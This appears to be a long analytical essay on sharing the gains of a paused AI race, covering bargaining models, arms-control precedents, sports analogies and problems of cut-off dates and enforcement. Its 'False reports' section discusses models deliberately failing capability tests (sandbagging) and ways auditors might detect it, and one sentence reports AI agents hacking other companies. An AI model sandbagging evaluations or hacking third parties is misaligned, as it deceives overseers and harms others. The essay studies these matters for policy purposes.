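This is larger than before, because the leader's no-deal payoff stays the same while there is less surplus to share. Leaving aside racing costs and damage beyond the prize, an agreement is worthwhile only if k exceeds 1 − r. A five-year pause, which leaves about 78% of the prize's value at 5% interest, is worthwhile only if the risk from racing is above 22%. For a permanent stop that preserves current revenue worth 40% of the prize, the risk must be above 60%. But if ruin would also cost each company $100 billion, a 20% risk justifies accepting a pot of about 40% of the prize.

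When a race is paused, most of the surplus may go to the leader without any payment. If the companies can later finish safely from their recorded positions, the pause raises the value of the leader's position from $65 billion to $81.25 billion, a gain of $16.25 billion, and its rival's from $15 billion to $18.75 billion, a gain of only $3.75 billion. To equalize the gains, the leader would have to pay its rival $6.25 billion, or promise it 7.7% of the prize if the leader wins. This may be surprising, since the rival is losing the race and might be expected to pay for a pause.

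### When both sides dislike risk

The analysis so far assumes that a dollar is worth the same to a developer whether it ends up rich or poor. This is a poor assumption for governments that could lose almost everything. Forethought's research essay *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (March 2026) drops it when considering a deal between the United States and China. In the essay's scenario, both countries know that without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to take nearly all future resources. They agree on each side's odds of gaining it, and both are averse to risk.

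In Forethought's example, the winner gets 10,000 units of resources and the loser gets 1. Each side's satisfaction, or *utility*, is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, so going from 10 units to 100 adds as much utility as going from 1,000 to 10,000. At even odds, racing has an expected utility of ½ × 4 + ½ × 0, or 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. An equal split would give each side 5,000 units, fifty times that guaranteed amount.

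The guaranteed amount that is just as good as a gamble is called its *certainty equivalent*. For a side whose chance of winning is p, it is 10^(4p) units. Forethought measures the surplus by subtracting both sides' certainty equivalents from the total:

10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p)).

| One side's chance of winning | Surplus in units |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 |
| 90% | 6,016 |
| 95% | 3,688 |
| 99% | 879 |

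No accident occurs in this example, and the total is 10,000 units with or without a deal, so the whole surplus comes from removing the risk of ending up with almost nothing. An equal split suits both sides whenever each has a chance of winning between about 8% and 92%. Outside that range, a deal is still possible but becomes very lopsided. A favorite with a 99% chance of winning would want at least 91% of the resources.

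A side with an 81.25% chance of winning, like the leader of the two companies, would accept as little as 18% of the resources. An equal split is therefore possible, but not necessarily the result. Sharing the surplus units equally would give the leader 59%, whereas Nash's rule, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains in utility, gives it about 80%. The weaker side has an 81.25% chance of being left with a single unit, so even a small share greatly increases its utility, and it is in a poor position to hold out for more. Aversion to risk widens the range of possible deals, but it can still leave the leader with nearly the share it would get under the distance rule.

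The width of the range also depends on the choice of logarithmic utility. In a simpler example, Forethought uses milder risk aversion, in which utility is the square root of resources. With square roots, the even gamble between 10,000 units and 1 is worth 2,550 units instead of 100, and an equal split suits both sides only when their chances are between about 30% and 70%. Companies are probably less averse to risk than governments, since their shareholders can own stock in several competitors.

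### Why waiting shrinks the surplus

Forethought concludes that two such powers should make a deal as early as possible, even if one is already ahead. Today's odds are the average of the odds both sides expect later, because otherwise they would already have changed their estimate. The surplus falls faster when the odds become more uneven than it rises when they become more even, so waiting reduces it on average.

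Suppose one side has an 80% chance today, and in a year its chance will be either 70% or 90%, with equal probability. The surplus today is 8,409 units. In a year it will be either 9,353 or 6,016, an average of 7,685.

If the two sides always share the surplus equally, the weaker one would rather sign now, because it would get 4,211 units today but expects 3,852 in a year. The stronger side has a reason to wait, but Forethought argues that the weaker side can offer it better terms for signing early and still do better than by waiting.

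This is correct, although the drop in the surplus is larger than the loss from waiting. If the two sides are sure to reach a deal next year, they will still have 10,000 units to divide, and they lose only certainty about the terms. The stronger side would sign today for as little as 6,091 units and the weaker side for 3,759, so signing now is worth only about 150 units to them together. They lose much more by waiting if the talks might fail during the year, or if they keep racing and might cause an accident.

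Another reason to start early is that, in the interrupted game, the same lead is worth more near the milestone. In Forethought's example, the surplus falls from about 9,400 units to 4,400 as the leader's chance of winning with a six-month lead rises from 69% to 94%. Both sides would accept an equal split at the start of that period, but the leader would refuse it by the end.

Two powers can agree early without halting early, though. They can fix their shares while the odds are still fairly even, then carry on developing AI until it becomes dangerous, so they don't give up years of useful progress.

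The main drawback is that people may sign before they understand what they are giving up. Forethought cites Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold them almost immediately for trivial sums, and a small number of insiders became extremely rich. Negotiators could limit the damage by dividing only some of the resources at first, or by agreeing to review the terms. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be.

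### Would the race continue without a deal?

The formula's no-deal payoffs apply only if both developers keep racing when they don't sign. Economists and philosophers have modelled the choice to keep racing and reached conflicting results.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that rational players will race even when they expect to lose from racing. Each can deploy artificial general intelligence first or let the other do so. A disaster would hurt both equally, whoever caused it, so its size does not affect whether going first is better than going second.

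Suppose deployment costs $10 billion, is safe with a probability of 80%, and otherwise costs each player $200 billion. If the winner takes everything, going first beats going second whenever the prize is worth more than $12.5 billion. But the expected gain from deploying is positive only if the prize is worth more than $62.5 billion. Tan calls the range between these values the *suicide region*, where players deploy at an expected loss because they would lose even more by letting the other go first. If the disaster costs $400 billion instead, the upper limit rises to $112.5 billion but the lower one stays the same, so the region grows without anyone being deterred.

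This result assumes that if one player waits, the other will deploy, with the same chance of disaster, so nobody can ensure that neither deploys. Tan therefore expects voluntary pauses to fail and minor disasters to have little effect. OpenAI's 2026 pause in model training, after its agents hacked other companies, is some evidence against the second prediction.

Tan's remedy is to share the prize. With the original numbers, whoever comes second would have to receive 44% of it before the players waited as long as would be best for both together. Because that share depends on who finishes second, the result is not a reason to prefer nearly equal shares to the distance rule. Unequal shares work as well as equal ones if the developers fix them beforehand. If the leader gets 81.25% and its rival 18.75% no matter which of them finishes, neither gains anything by hurrying.

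Sharing doesn't help if each developer believes that it is the safer one. Suppose a company thinks it has an 80% chance of deploying safely and its rival has a 70% chance. Going first would reduce its expected loss from a $200 billion disaster by $20 billion. That is more than the $10 billion cost of deployment, so the company would want to go first even if it had no claim to the prize. Tan observes that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified their part in the race by claiming to be safer than the alternatives.

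Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the RAND Corporation, are more hopeful. Two countries each choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one. The first to succeed receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both bear a cost c. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has only a chance x of being first, where x is less than one half. Each country will accelerate regardless of what the other does if

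(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

With a first prize of $100 billion, a second prize of $20 billion and an x of 30%, the left side is $16 billion. If the shared cost is lower than that, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the cost is higher, each prefers the normal pace as long as the other keeps to it. Moving $20 billion from the first prize to the second would lower the left side to $8 billion, so an agreement to share the gains could end the dilemma by itself.

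The key assumption is that the two countries avoid the danger completely if both hold back. If one accelerates, both face the danger anyway, so the other may as well accelerate too. This is the same as Tan's result. The models disagree because the rival is already racing in Tan's model, while in RAND's it may not be.

RAND also considers a version in which the countries earn money while they wait, and AGI may or may not arrive in each round. Suppose the shared cost is $10 billion, so acceleration is still tempting. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in each round, cooperation requires a normal pace to earn a country $6 billion more per round than accelerating alone would. With a 10% chance, the required difference is about $0.7 billion. Cooperation is therefore easier when AGI is far away, at least if a slower pace earns more in the meantime. The model also assumes that both countries see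 the same risks and rewards and that one of them is certain to succeed.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which states may stop racing without any deal. In this model, racing carries a 15% risk of losing control of superintelligence, and pausing carries none. The 15% is a judgment based on surveys of AI researchers, whose median estimate for human extinction is often about 5%. The most important factor is C, the cost of losing control relative to the benefit of a safe win. Unlike some earlier models, this one allows C to be greater than 1.

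Their equations give clear thresholds for a leader with an 81.25% chance of winning, if the winner takes everything and there is little doubt that superintelligence is possible:

- Both race if C is below 2.7.
- The leader pauses and the follower races if C is between 2.7 and 3.2.
- Both pause if C is above 3.2.

If the two sides are level, both race when C is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause only if it trusts the other to do the same. Sharing the gains also makes a pause easier here. If the loser were guaranteed benefits worth 30% of a safe win, the follower with an 18.75% chance would be willing to join a pause once C reached 1.9, instead of 3.2.

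This result depends on a generous definition of pausing, in which one side still reaches superintelligence safely when both sides pause, and the leader keeps its 81.25% chance of being that side. The leader would lose much more from a halt that prevented anyone from finishing. The model also depends on what governments believe about C. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary of the paper for general readers by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, concedes that current investment suggests the major powers still think racing is worth the risk.

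Each of these outcomes implies different no-deal payoffs, and so a different division. With Roussel and colleagues' 15% risk and an equal split of the surplus, the leader's share of the pot would be:

| What happens without a deal | Leader's share |
|---|---|
| Both pause and finish safely | 81.25% |
| Both race | 76.6% |
| The leader pauses and the follower races | 53% |

If both would pause anyway, a deal adds nothing and the distance rule applies unchanged. A leader that would pause alone is in a much weaker position, because its chance of winning falls from 81% to 49% while its rival keeps racing. Anthropic has shown it will delay a training run without asking for anything in return, and its competitors could reasonably take that into account when they negotiate.

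## The case for dividing by the lead already built

Governments that have halted an arms race have usually started from the weapons each side already had. The powers that limited battleships in 1922 and missiles in 1972 did not calculate who would have won the race. These agreements are the best evidence for the lead rule, but there are also arguments for it, and the most natural one is based on what people have earned.

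### Earned claims

A developer that has completed eight of the ten steps paid for those eight and took the risk that they would fail. Nobody knows whether it would have completed the last two. One could therefore argue that a fair division should reward the work a developer has done, not the work a forecaster thinks it would have gone on to do.

Many people accept part of this argument. In *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals* (2007), Cappelen, Hole and colleagues ran an experiment with 96 first-year students at a Norwegian business school. Each student received 300 kroner, about $50, and could invest up to 200 in each of two games. The researchers randomly assigned each student a return of double or quadruple the investment. The students then saw what their partner in each game had invested and earned, and proposed a division of the joint income. A random draw decided whose proposal took effect,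 so proposing a fair division could cost a student money.

Suppose one student invests 200 at the high rate and makes 800, while the partner invests 100 at the low rate and makes 200. Strict egalitarians would give each of them 500. Libertarians would let each student keep what they made. Liberal egalitarians hold people responsible for their choices but not for their luck, so they would divide the money in proportion to the investments, 667 to 333. The researchers used the way each student's proposals varied between situations to estimate that 43.5% were strict egalitarians, 38.1% liberal egalitarians and 18.4% libertarians.

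A majority therefore cared about what the partner had put in. But only the libertarians' view matches the lead rule, which rewards results even when they come from luck. If two AI companies had each spent $50 billion, and purely by chance one had completed eight steps and the other six, a liberal egalitarian would divide the gains equally.

The students also looked after themselves. They offered their partners 27.1% of the income on average, and 31% of the offers were zero. In the researchers' model, a student who considers *m* a fair share of a total X keeps

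m + γX/β,

where γ is the weight the student puts on money and β the weight on fairness. By their estimates, a student with a typical concern for fairness who believed in an equal split of 1,000 kroner would offer 350. Companies that answer to shareholders would probably offer less.

The experiment doesn't test the distance rule, because the students divided income that already existed, while much of the pot in an AI race may not exist yet. The distance rule also rewards past work, and in the two-company example it gives the leader much more for that work than the lead rule does. The company that had built less would therefore be the one arguing for the lead rule, on the grounds that everybody should be paid for what they had built.

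### Counting what exists

A more practical argument is that auditors can measure the lead by counting chips, data centres and revenue, while the remaining distance has to be forecast. To apply the distance rule, developers have to agree on a milestone, the length of a step and each developer's speed.

The lead rule avoids the argument about where the race ends, but it requires a starting point for measuring progress. AI capability has no natural zero, unlike naval tonnage, which is zero for a country without ships. On the AI Futures Project's figures for the Epoch Capabilities Index, a leader with 161 points and a rival six months behind with 153.5 would divide the pot 51.2% to 48.8%. If the developers counted only points above the frontier's level two years earlier, which was about 30 points lower at the estimated rate, the ratio would be 30 to 22.5 and the leader would get 57.1%. The index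 provides no reason to prefer either starting point.

Developers could avoid this problem by counting chips or revenue, but those are only part of what puts a company ahead. A company with fewer chips but better algorithms would get too small a share of the gains.

### Leaving the ranking alone

Developers may also agree to the lead rule more readily. None of them has to pay a rival or give up first place, and each can compare the terms with its current position. Amodei's promise that pacing would let developers keep their commercial advantage has the same appeal.

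Dividing by the lead already built appeals mostly to the leader, though. Karpf objects that Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing practices that Anthropic has already adopted, which would give the company an advantage over its competitors. Governments have also rejected freezes that would have kept them behind. According to NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*, the United States proposed a verified freeze on strategic nuclear weapons in January 1964, and the Soviet Union turned it down because the Americans had more of them.

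Even a leader may refuse its share under the lead rule. In the two-company example, the leader does better by racing unless racing is quite dangerous.

### Battleships, 1921–22

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were racing to build battleships. In November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that they scrap most of the ships under construction and build no new capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) for at least ten years (Harding and Hughes, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1921). Under his plan, the United States would give up 15 unfinished ships on which it had already spent more than $330 million.

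According to Douglas's *The Submarine and the Washington Conference of 1921*, the American navy's General Board first drew up limits based on "naval needs", which would have made the American fleet larger. Theodore Roosevelt Jr., the assistant secretary of the navy, and Admiral Pratt then had the idea of using existing strength instead.

They measured strength in tons of capital ships and gave partial credit for unfinished ones. A half-completed ship counted for half its tonnage, according to a press report from that November held by the National Library of New Zealand. Hughes wrote in the State Department telegram *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)* that this count put the ratio of the American fleet to the Japanese nearer 10 to 5 than 10 to 6, and that he had offered 10 to 6 "to be very liberal".

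Japan's delegation counted differently. It initially put existing British, American and Japanese tonnage at a ratio of 147 to 100 to 70.5, according to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War. The difference probably came largely from unfinished ships, since the United States was building more of them than Britain and Japan combined. So even though anyone could inspect the ships, Japan's strength was 50% or 70% of America's depending on the method.

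Giving partial credit for unfinished ships also brought the count closer to the distance rule. A half-built battleship can't fight, so its value lies mainly in the chance to finish it. If Hughes had counted the fleets as they would have stood once every country finished its ships, the United States would probably have done even better.

Much of the trouble was over one ship, Japan's *Mutsu*. Hughes had listed it as launched but unfinished and wanted it scrapped, while Japanese newspapers insisted it was already in commission. According to a later report in the National Library of New Zealand, it was 98% complete. Japan kept the ship, and to preserve the ratio, the United States finished two battleships that were about 60% complete and Britain got permission to build two new ones. AI developers could similarly disagree about whether a model that is 98% of the way through training counts as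 already built.

Japan had asked for a ratio of 10 to 7 to be secure in its own waters. It accepted 10 to 6 after it got to keep the *Mutsu* and the United States and Britain agreed not to fortify their Pacific possessions. France wanted 3.5 on a scale where the two largest navies had 5. It settled for 1.67, but refused to extend the ratio to submarines and smaller warships. As a result, the treaty limited capital ships and aircraft carriers but not the numbers of cruisers, destroyers or submarines, and the British and Americans quarrelled over cruisers for years.

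The treaty lasted almost 15 years. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito explained that his government wanted to end the ratio system. In the statement printed in Papers Past's *Full Security*, Japan complained of an "inferior ratio" and asked for a common upper limit instead.

The American answer changed the justification for unequal fleets. In 1921 Hughes had told his ambassador that to argue from national needs was "simply to go back to competitive building". But Hull (1934), in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, defended unequal fleets by saying that countries had "varying and different defensive needs". The relative sizes of the fleets when the race stopped had been a convenient starting point, but 13 years later they were no longer much of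 a reason for Japan to have the smaller fleet.

### Missile launchers, 1972

The SALT I interim agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of missile launchers, meaning silos on land and launch tubes on submarines. Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America* (2021) gives these figures:

| Launchers | United States | Soviet Union |
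|---|---|---|
| On land, working or under construction | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| On submarines, base level | 656 | 740 |
| On submarines, ceiling | 710 | 950 |

To go from the base level to the ceiling, either side had to dismantle an older launcher for each new one. Unfinished launchers counted in full, however incomplete they were, and each side could finish them. This favored the Soviet Union on land, where the United States had nothing under construction.

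Before any replacements, the figures add up to 1,710 American launchers and 2,358 Soviet ones. The encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties* puts the Soviet total at 2,348, and a newspaper editorial reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972) puts it at 2,130. The two delegations failed to agree on what counted as a heavy missile, so the Americans announced their own definition.

Senator Henry Jackson objected to the unequal numbers. The Nixon administration replied that the United States was ahead in multiple warheads, long-range bombers and overseas bases, none of which the agreement counted. Jackson answered that "you cannot freeze technology", so the American lead in technology might not last as long as the Soviet lead in launchers. In September 1972 Congress urged the president to make sure that any later treaty set American limits at least as high as the Soviet ones.

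American officials also defended the agreement by pointing to where the race was heading. The briefing notes *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972) estimate that the Soviets were building eight or nine missile submarines a year. In five years they could have had 80 to 85 modern submarines with more than 1,000 missiles, while the next American system could not be ready before 1978 or 1979. The agreement limited the Soviets to 62 submarines and 950 missiles. The negotiators had frozen what each side had built, but officials defended the terms by comparing them with the probable result of continuing the race, which is the same comparison the distance rule starts from.

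The agreement was meant to last five years. In September 1977 each government announced separately that it would keep to the limits while they negotiated a successor, and the United States abandoned them in May 1986. *Memorandum From Robert Linhard and Sven Kraemer of the National Security Council* advised the White House to drop the limits. It accused the Soviets of violations but also objected to the "basic inequities" of letting them keep more launchers.

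In both cases, the race in the weapons covered by the agreement stopped for about 14 years, much longer than any AI company has offered to wait. No government has signed an agreement based on the distance rule. But each agreement was ended by the side with the smaller allowance, Japan in the first case and the United States in the second. Competition also moved to whatever the negotiators had left out. SALT I did not limit the number of warheads per missile, so each side could put more warheads on the same number of launchers. An AI agreement that froze chips would similarly leave companies free to compete on algorithms.

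The same rule has a shorter history with pollution permits. When the European Union opened its carbon market in 2005, governments gave companies most of their permits free, largely in proportion to past emissions. Critics complained that this rewarded the biggest polluters and penalized companies that had cut emissions early. Power companies also charged customers for the value of permits they had received free. From 2013, most power producers had to buy their permits at auction, and factories received free permits based on the emissions of the most efficient plants in their industry. Dividing the gains by the lead already built would put an AI company that had voluntarily slowed down before a pause in the same position as the companies that cut emissions early.

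### Cricket and football

Some sports have moved in the opposite direction. In one-day cricket, each side bats for a fixed number of overs (sets of six balls) and can lose ten wickets, so rain during the second side's turn can leave the match unfinished. Organizers used to decide such matches by comparing runs per over, ignoring wickets lost. If the first side had made 250 in 50 overs, a second side with 130 after 25 overs was ahead, even with eight wickets lost and little hope of reaching 250.

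The statisticians Frank Duckworth and Tony Lewis replaced this rule in the late 1990s with a table that values the overs and wickets a side still has. If the side has lost two wickets and used 40% of its resources, it needs 100 runs to be level. If it has lost eight wickets and used 90%, it needs 225. A score of 130 therefore puts it well ahead in the first case and far behind in the second. Cricket still uses a version of the method, as Van Eetvelde, Hvattum and Ley (2021) note in *The Probabilistic Final Standing Calculator*. However, the method only decides who wins, so a side that is one run ahead gets the whole match rather than a share that reflects its chance of winning.

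Van Eetvelde and colleagues study a harder case, the football seasons that the pandemic cut short in 2020. The French league stopped in April, when its teams had played 27 or 28 of their 38 matches, and ranked them by points per match. This annoyed clubs that had mostly weak opponents left to play. The Dutch league named no champion and relegated nobody. Belgium's league relegated teams using the table when play stopped, but later had to reverse the decision.

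To find out how the French season might have ended, the researchers estimated each team's strength from the goals in the matches already played, then simulated the remaining matches 100,000 times. Ranking the teams by their average finish left the top four and bottom five where the league had put them, but changed the middle considerably. Almost all of Lyon's defeats had been by a single goal, and the model rated it the second-strongest team in the country. It rose from seventh to fifth, which would have earned it a place in European competition, while Nice fell from fifth to ninth. Amiens, which the league relegated, had about a 32% chance of staying up.

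Even where the rankings agree, the two rules can divide money very differently. Paris Saint-Germain had 68 points and Marseille 56. Dividing a prize for the title between them in proportion to their points would have given Paris 55%. But Paris won the title in practically every simulation, so the distance rule would have given it almost everything.

The researchers also propose dividing the prize money by Pascal and Fermat's rule, applied to a league of 20 teams. Each club would receive the prize for its official rank, then pay into a compensation fund or draw from it so that it ended up with the amount it could have expected from playing on. Marseille had a 77% chance of finishing second, 18% of finishing third and 5% of finishing fourth. If those places were worth €30 million, €20 million and €10 million, Marseille would collect €30 million and pay €2.8 million into the fund.

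They could also check whether their forecasts were good enough to use. They took 15 completed seasons from five countries, pretended to stop each one after every round of matches, and compared the predictions with what actually happened. After 10 to 25 rounds, their simple model usually did about as well as two more elaborate ones. Nobody can do this for AI, because no races to the same milestone have been completed. Football also has a fixed number of matches, so nobody has to guess when the season ends.

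### Where the two rules agree

If two developers are level, both rules give each of them half. When one is ahead, the answer depends on how much of the race is over. With a two-step lead in a race to ten, and equal speeds, the leader gets:

| Score | Lead rule | Distance rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2–0 | 100% | 68.5% |
| 3–1 | 75% | 69.6% |
| 4–2 | 66.7% | 70.9% |
| 6–4 | 60% | 74.6% |
| 8–6 | 57.1% | 81.3% |
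| 9–7 | 56.3% | 87.5% |

The shares cross between 3–1 and 4–2. There is a simple way to find this point for other races. Let L be the lead, T the number of steps the two developers have taken in total, and R the largest number of rounds that can remain. The lead rule gives the leader ½ + L/(2T). For a small lead, the normal approximation to the distance rule is about ½ + 0.4L/√R. The lead cancels when the two are equal, which leaves

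R ≈ 0.64T².

In a race to ten, the distance rule starts to give the leader more than the lead rule does after about five steps in total. In a race to 100, this happens after about 17 steps, when a leader at 9–8 gets 52.9% under the lead rule and 53.0% under the distance rule. The lead rule therefore favors the leader only near the start, which is a very small part of a long race. After that, the leader should want the distance rule and the follower should want the lead rule. But a leader who could persuade everyone that the race began only recently would make T, the total number of steps taken, small again, and might then prefer the lead rule.

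The choice between the two rules also matters less if the race is only suspended, because neither rule then requires compensation for the prize itself. Hughes's naval holiday and SALT I were both temporary halts, which may have made their unequal terms easier to accept.

After a permanent stop, the developers could use each rule for a different part of the pot. Customers and revenue come from what each company has already built, so the lead rule suits them. A buyout of the chance to reach the milestone should follow the distance rule, if someone can fund it. If existing business made up $40 billion of a $100 billion pot and the buyout $60 billion, the leader at 8–6 would receive $22.9 billion from the existing business and $48.8 billion from the buyout, or 71.6% of the total.

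## Preventing a sprint before the cut-off and default after it

Any rule that divides the pot by position needs a *cut-off date*, the day on which auditors measure the positions. Developers who know the date in advance have a reason to sprint towards it, and how strong that reason is depends on the rule. Suppose two equally fast developers are level in a race to ten, and one of them completes an extra step just before the cut-off. Its share of the pot rises by this many percentage points:

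| Score before the extra step | Distance rule | Lead rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0–0 | 9.3 | 50 |
| 2–2 | 10.5 | 10 |
| 4–4 | 12.3 | 5.6 |
| 6–6 | 15.6 | 3.8 |
| 8–8 | 25 | 2.9 |

The lead rule rewards a sprint most at the start of a race, when the systems are probably not yet dangerous, whereas the distance rule rewards it most near the milestone. If the pot is $100 billion and the racers are tied at 8–8, one more step earns a racer $25 billion under the distance rule and $2.9 billion under the lead rule.

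If each company normally takes two months per step and can double its speed for the last month, sprinting adds half a step on average. That is worth about $12 billion under the distance rule and $1.5 billion under the lead rule, so a sprint that costs $5 billion is profitable only under the distance rule. If both companies sprint, neither gains on average, but each spends $5 billion and they take some of the most dangerous steps in the race at double speed.

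Under the distance rule, a step earns a company only what it adds to the chance of winning, so the step is worth the same as in an open race. But a cut-off gives the company a reason to put off safety tests and anything else that can wait, because only the steps it completes by that date count. In an open race, it could spend this month on the tests and make up the ground later.

Correcting the shares for speed can make this worse. Suppose auditors judge speed only from the last few rounds, where the score is 2–2 before the extra step and 3–2 after it. If they learn from that score as described earlier, the step at 8–8 earns 28.6 points instead of 25, because the company looks faster as well as closer to the finish.

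### Claims built up before a baseline

China's refrigerant makers sprinted in this way. Under the Kigali Amendment, a 2016 addition to the treaty that protects the ozone layer, China's baseline for a family of gases called HFCs depended on its production and use from 2020 to 2022. Companies expected the government to divide the national quota by each company's output in those years, so they added capacity and sold common refrigerants at or below cost to keep their output high. Averaging over three years didn't prevent this, because everyone knew in advance which years would count.

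Fishery managers call the same behavior "fishing for history". If they plan to divide a catch limit according to past catches, crews have a reason to land more fish now, which depletes the stock that the limit is supposed to protect. American regulators therefore often announce a *control date* and warn that catches after it may not count. Alaska's halibut fleet started fishing under individual quotas in 1995, but the quotas depended on catches in each owner's best five years from 1984 to 1990. The regional council approved the scheme in 1991, when it was too late to catch more fish in those years.

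### Choosing the date

A cut-off date in the past is also the simplest remedy for AI developers. It may be easier to apply in AI than in fisheries, because auditors can test saved copies of models from that date instead of relying on old logbooks.

A past cut-off date, however, ignores real progress made since then. If two companies were level at 8–8 on that date and one has since moved to 9–8, the leader gets only 50% although its chance of winning is now 75%. The leader would do better to race unless racing had at least a one-in-three chance of ruining the prize. So the date has to be old enough that nobody could prepare for it and recent enough that the current leader will accept it. For the American companies, a date before Amodei's essay of September 12 would be hard to manipulate, but they have released considerably stronger models since.

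Averaging weakens the incentive for a last-minute sprint but does not remove it. If auditors calculate the shares once a month for six months and take the average, a step completed at 8–8 just before the last measurement earns about 4 points instead of 25. A step completed before the first measurement still earns the full 25, so companies that know the schedule would sprint earlier. Choosing one of the six measurements at random would give them the same average reward, but the result would depend more on luck.

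Signing an agreement long before anyone needs it helps only if the developers agree on fixed percentages. If they sign a formula, the shares still depend on their positions at a later date, and each company knows exactly what a sprint will earn. Fixed percentages remove that reason to sprint, but the less the shares respond to later progress, the more tempting it is for whoever pulls ahead to break the agreement. For example, a company that accepted an equal split at 0–0 and now leads 8–6 has an 81.25% chance of winning if it walks away.

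Forethought favors signing early but acknowledges that a country has a strong reason to defect once it becomes confident it can take most resources for itself. Sanctions or a bad reputation matter little to a country that is about to dominate the others.

### False reports

A developer can also gain by misrepresenting how far it is from the milestone. It wants to look close before the cut-off date, but it may want to look further away when a suspended race restarts, because compensation depends on how much ground it has lost. Suppose the leader in the two-company example still needs two steps but persuades the auditors that it needs three. Its chance of winning appears to have fallen from 81.25% to 65.6%, so it can claim 15.6% of the pot even though it has lost no ground.

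Exaggerated progress is easier to detect than understated progress. Testers can ask a company that says it is one step from the milestone to prove it on unpublished tasks, which a weak model can't pass by trying harder. But a strong model can fail on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*, or the company can keep its best model out of the test.

The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect sandbagging. They could train the model further on AI research tasks to see whether a hidden ability appears. They could also have AI systems review the company's research for signs that the company trained a model to score badly. Neither method works on a model the auditors don't know about. To find such a model, they would have to compare the company's training records with the number of chips it owns and how heavily it uses them.

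Companies can also prepare for a pause without lying. The AI Futures Project suggests that a simple way to enforce a pause is to make companies use all their computing power to serve customers, but warns that they could generate and store training data beforehand. A company that did this might finish a step soon after the restart, even though it had truthfully reported the step as unfinished.

### Why a promise to pay may not last

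Once the shares are settled, somebody has to pay them, possibly for years. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) describes a *commitment problem*, in which two rivals can fail to reach a bargain that both prefer to fighting because one of them would later have a reason to break it. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) links this problem to large, rapid shifts in power. A party that expects to grow stronger can't credibly promise to keep paying its rival, because the rival may soon be unable to enforce the promise.

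The problem is clearest when the follower stops and the leader carries on. In the two-company example, the follower's chance of winning is worth $18.75 billion. The leader could promise to pay that amount once it reaches the milestone. After the leader's next step, however, that chance would be worth only $6.25 billion if the follower resumed racing. After the final step it would be worth nothing, and the follower would have only the leader's promise to rely on.

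A careful follower would ask for $12.5 billion before the leader's next step and $6.25 billion before the last one, so that it is paid for each part of its chance of winning before losing that part. But then the leader has to trust the follower, which could take the $12.5 billion and resume racing with its chance intact. Smaller, more frequent payments limit how much either side can gain by cheating, provided they can agree on how far the leader has advanced between payments.

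The problem is less severe if both developers stop, because the leader doesn't pull further ahead. Who is paying also matters. If the follower stops paying, the leader has a strong threat because it can resume racing from in front. The follower has a weaker threat when the leader is the one paying, especially if its researchers have left during a long pause.

### Paying with technology

*The IAEA Solution*, by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, proposes paying the follower with technical knowledge instead of cash. It is named after the agency that helps countries use nuclear energy and inspects them for signs of weapons programs. In the paper's model, the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The follower can still threaten to resume racing if the leader breaks its promise, so the arrangement can work when the leader can't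 credibly promise to keep paying cash.

The interrupted game gives a rough idea of how much difference this makes. Suppose the leader needs six more steps and the follower needs eight. If the follower stops in return for cash, it still needs eight steps however far the leader gets. If the leader instead shares enough to keep it two steps behind, the follower's chance of winning a renewed race falls much more slowly:

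| Steps the leader still needs | Follower's chance if paid in cash | Follower's chance if paid in technology |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 29.1% | 29.1% |
| 5 | 19.4% | 27.4% |
| 4 | 11.3% | 25.4% |
| 3 | 5.5% | 22.7% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 18.8% |
| 1 | 0.4% | 12.5% |

With one step left, a leader that has been paying cash risks almost nothing by ending its payments, while one that has been sharing technology would still face a one-in-eight chance of losing the race if it stopped sharing.

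Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards for being first are high, the two sides can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. For example, suppose the prize is $100 billion and the leader needs two more steps to win it. Sharing the leader's technology would be worth $20 billion to the follower and cost the leader $15 billion in lost sales.

- If the follower is one step behind, its chance of winning is worth $31 billion, so it refuses the technology and races.
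- If it is two steps behind, its chance is worth $18.75 billion. It prefers the technology, and the leader prefers to share.
- If it is three steps behind, its chance is worth only $11 billion. It would gladly accept, but the leader would rather race than give up $15 billion.

Stafford and Trager also find that such deals don't require either side to monitor the other perfectly, which is encouraging because AI research is hard to monitor. But the leader has to share discoveries that are useful to the follower without helping it too much with the technology the follower has promised not to pursue. This could be difficult in AI, where the same model may write business software and help to build its successor.

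*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* warns that sharing AI technology could narrow the gap and lead a country to join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. A deal that compensated China with advanced chips or methods would also conflict with Amodei's plan to keep American export controls in place.

### Secret progress during a pause

A company can also take the payment and keep working in secret. Voluntary promises to slow down are fragile even without payments. In the model from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), labs do best as a group if they all limit the share of computing power they spend on research, but once they agree on a limit, each would gain by speeding up again.

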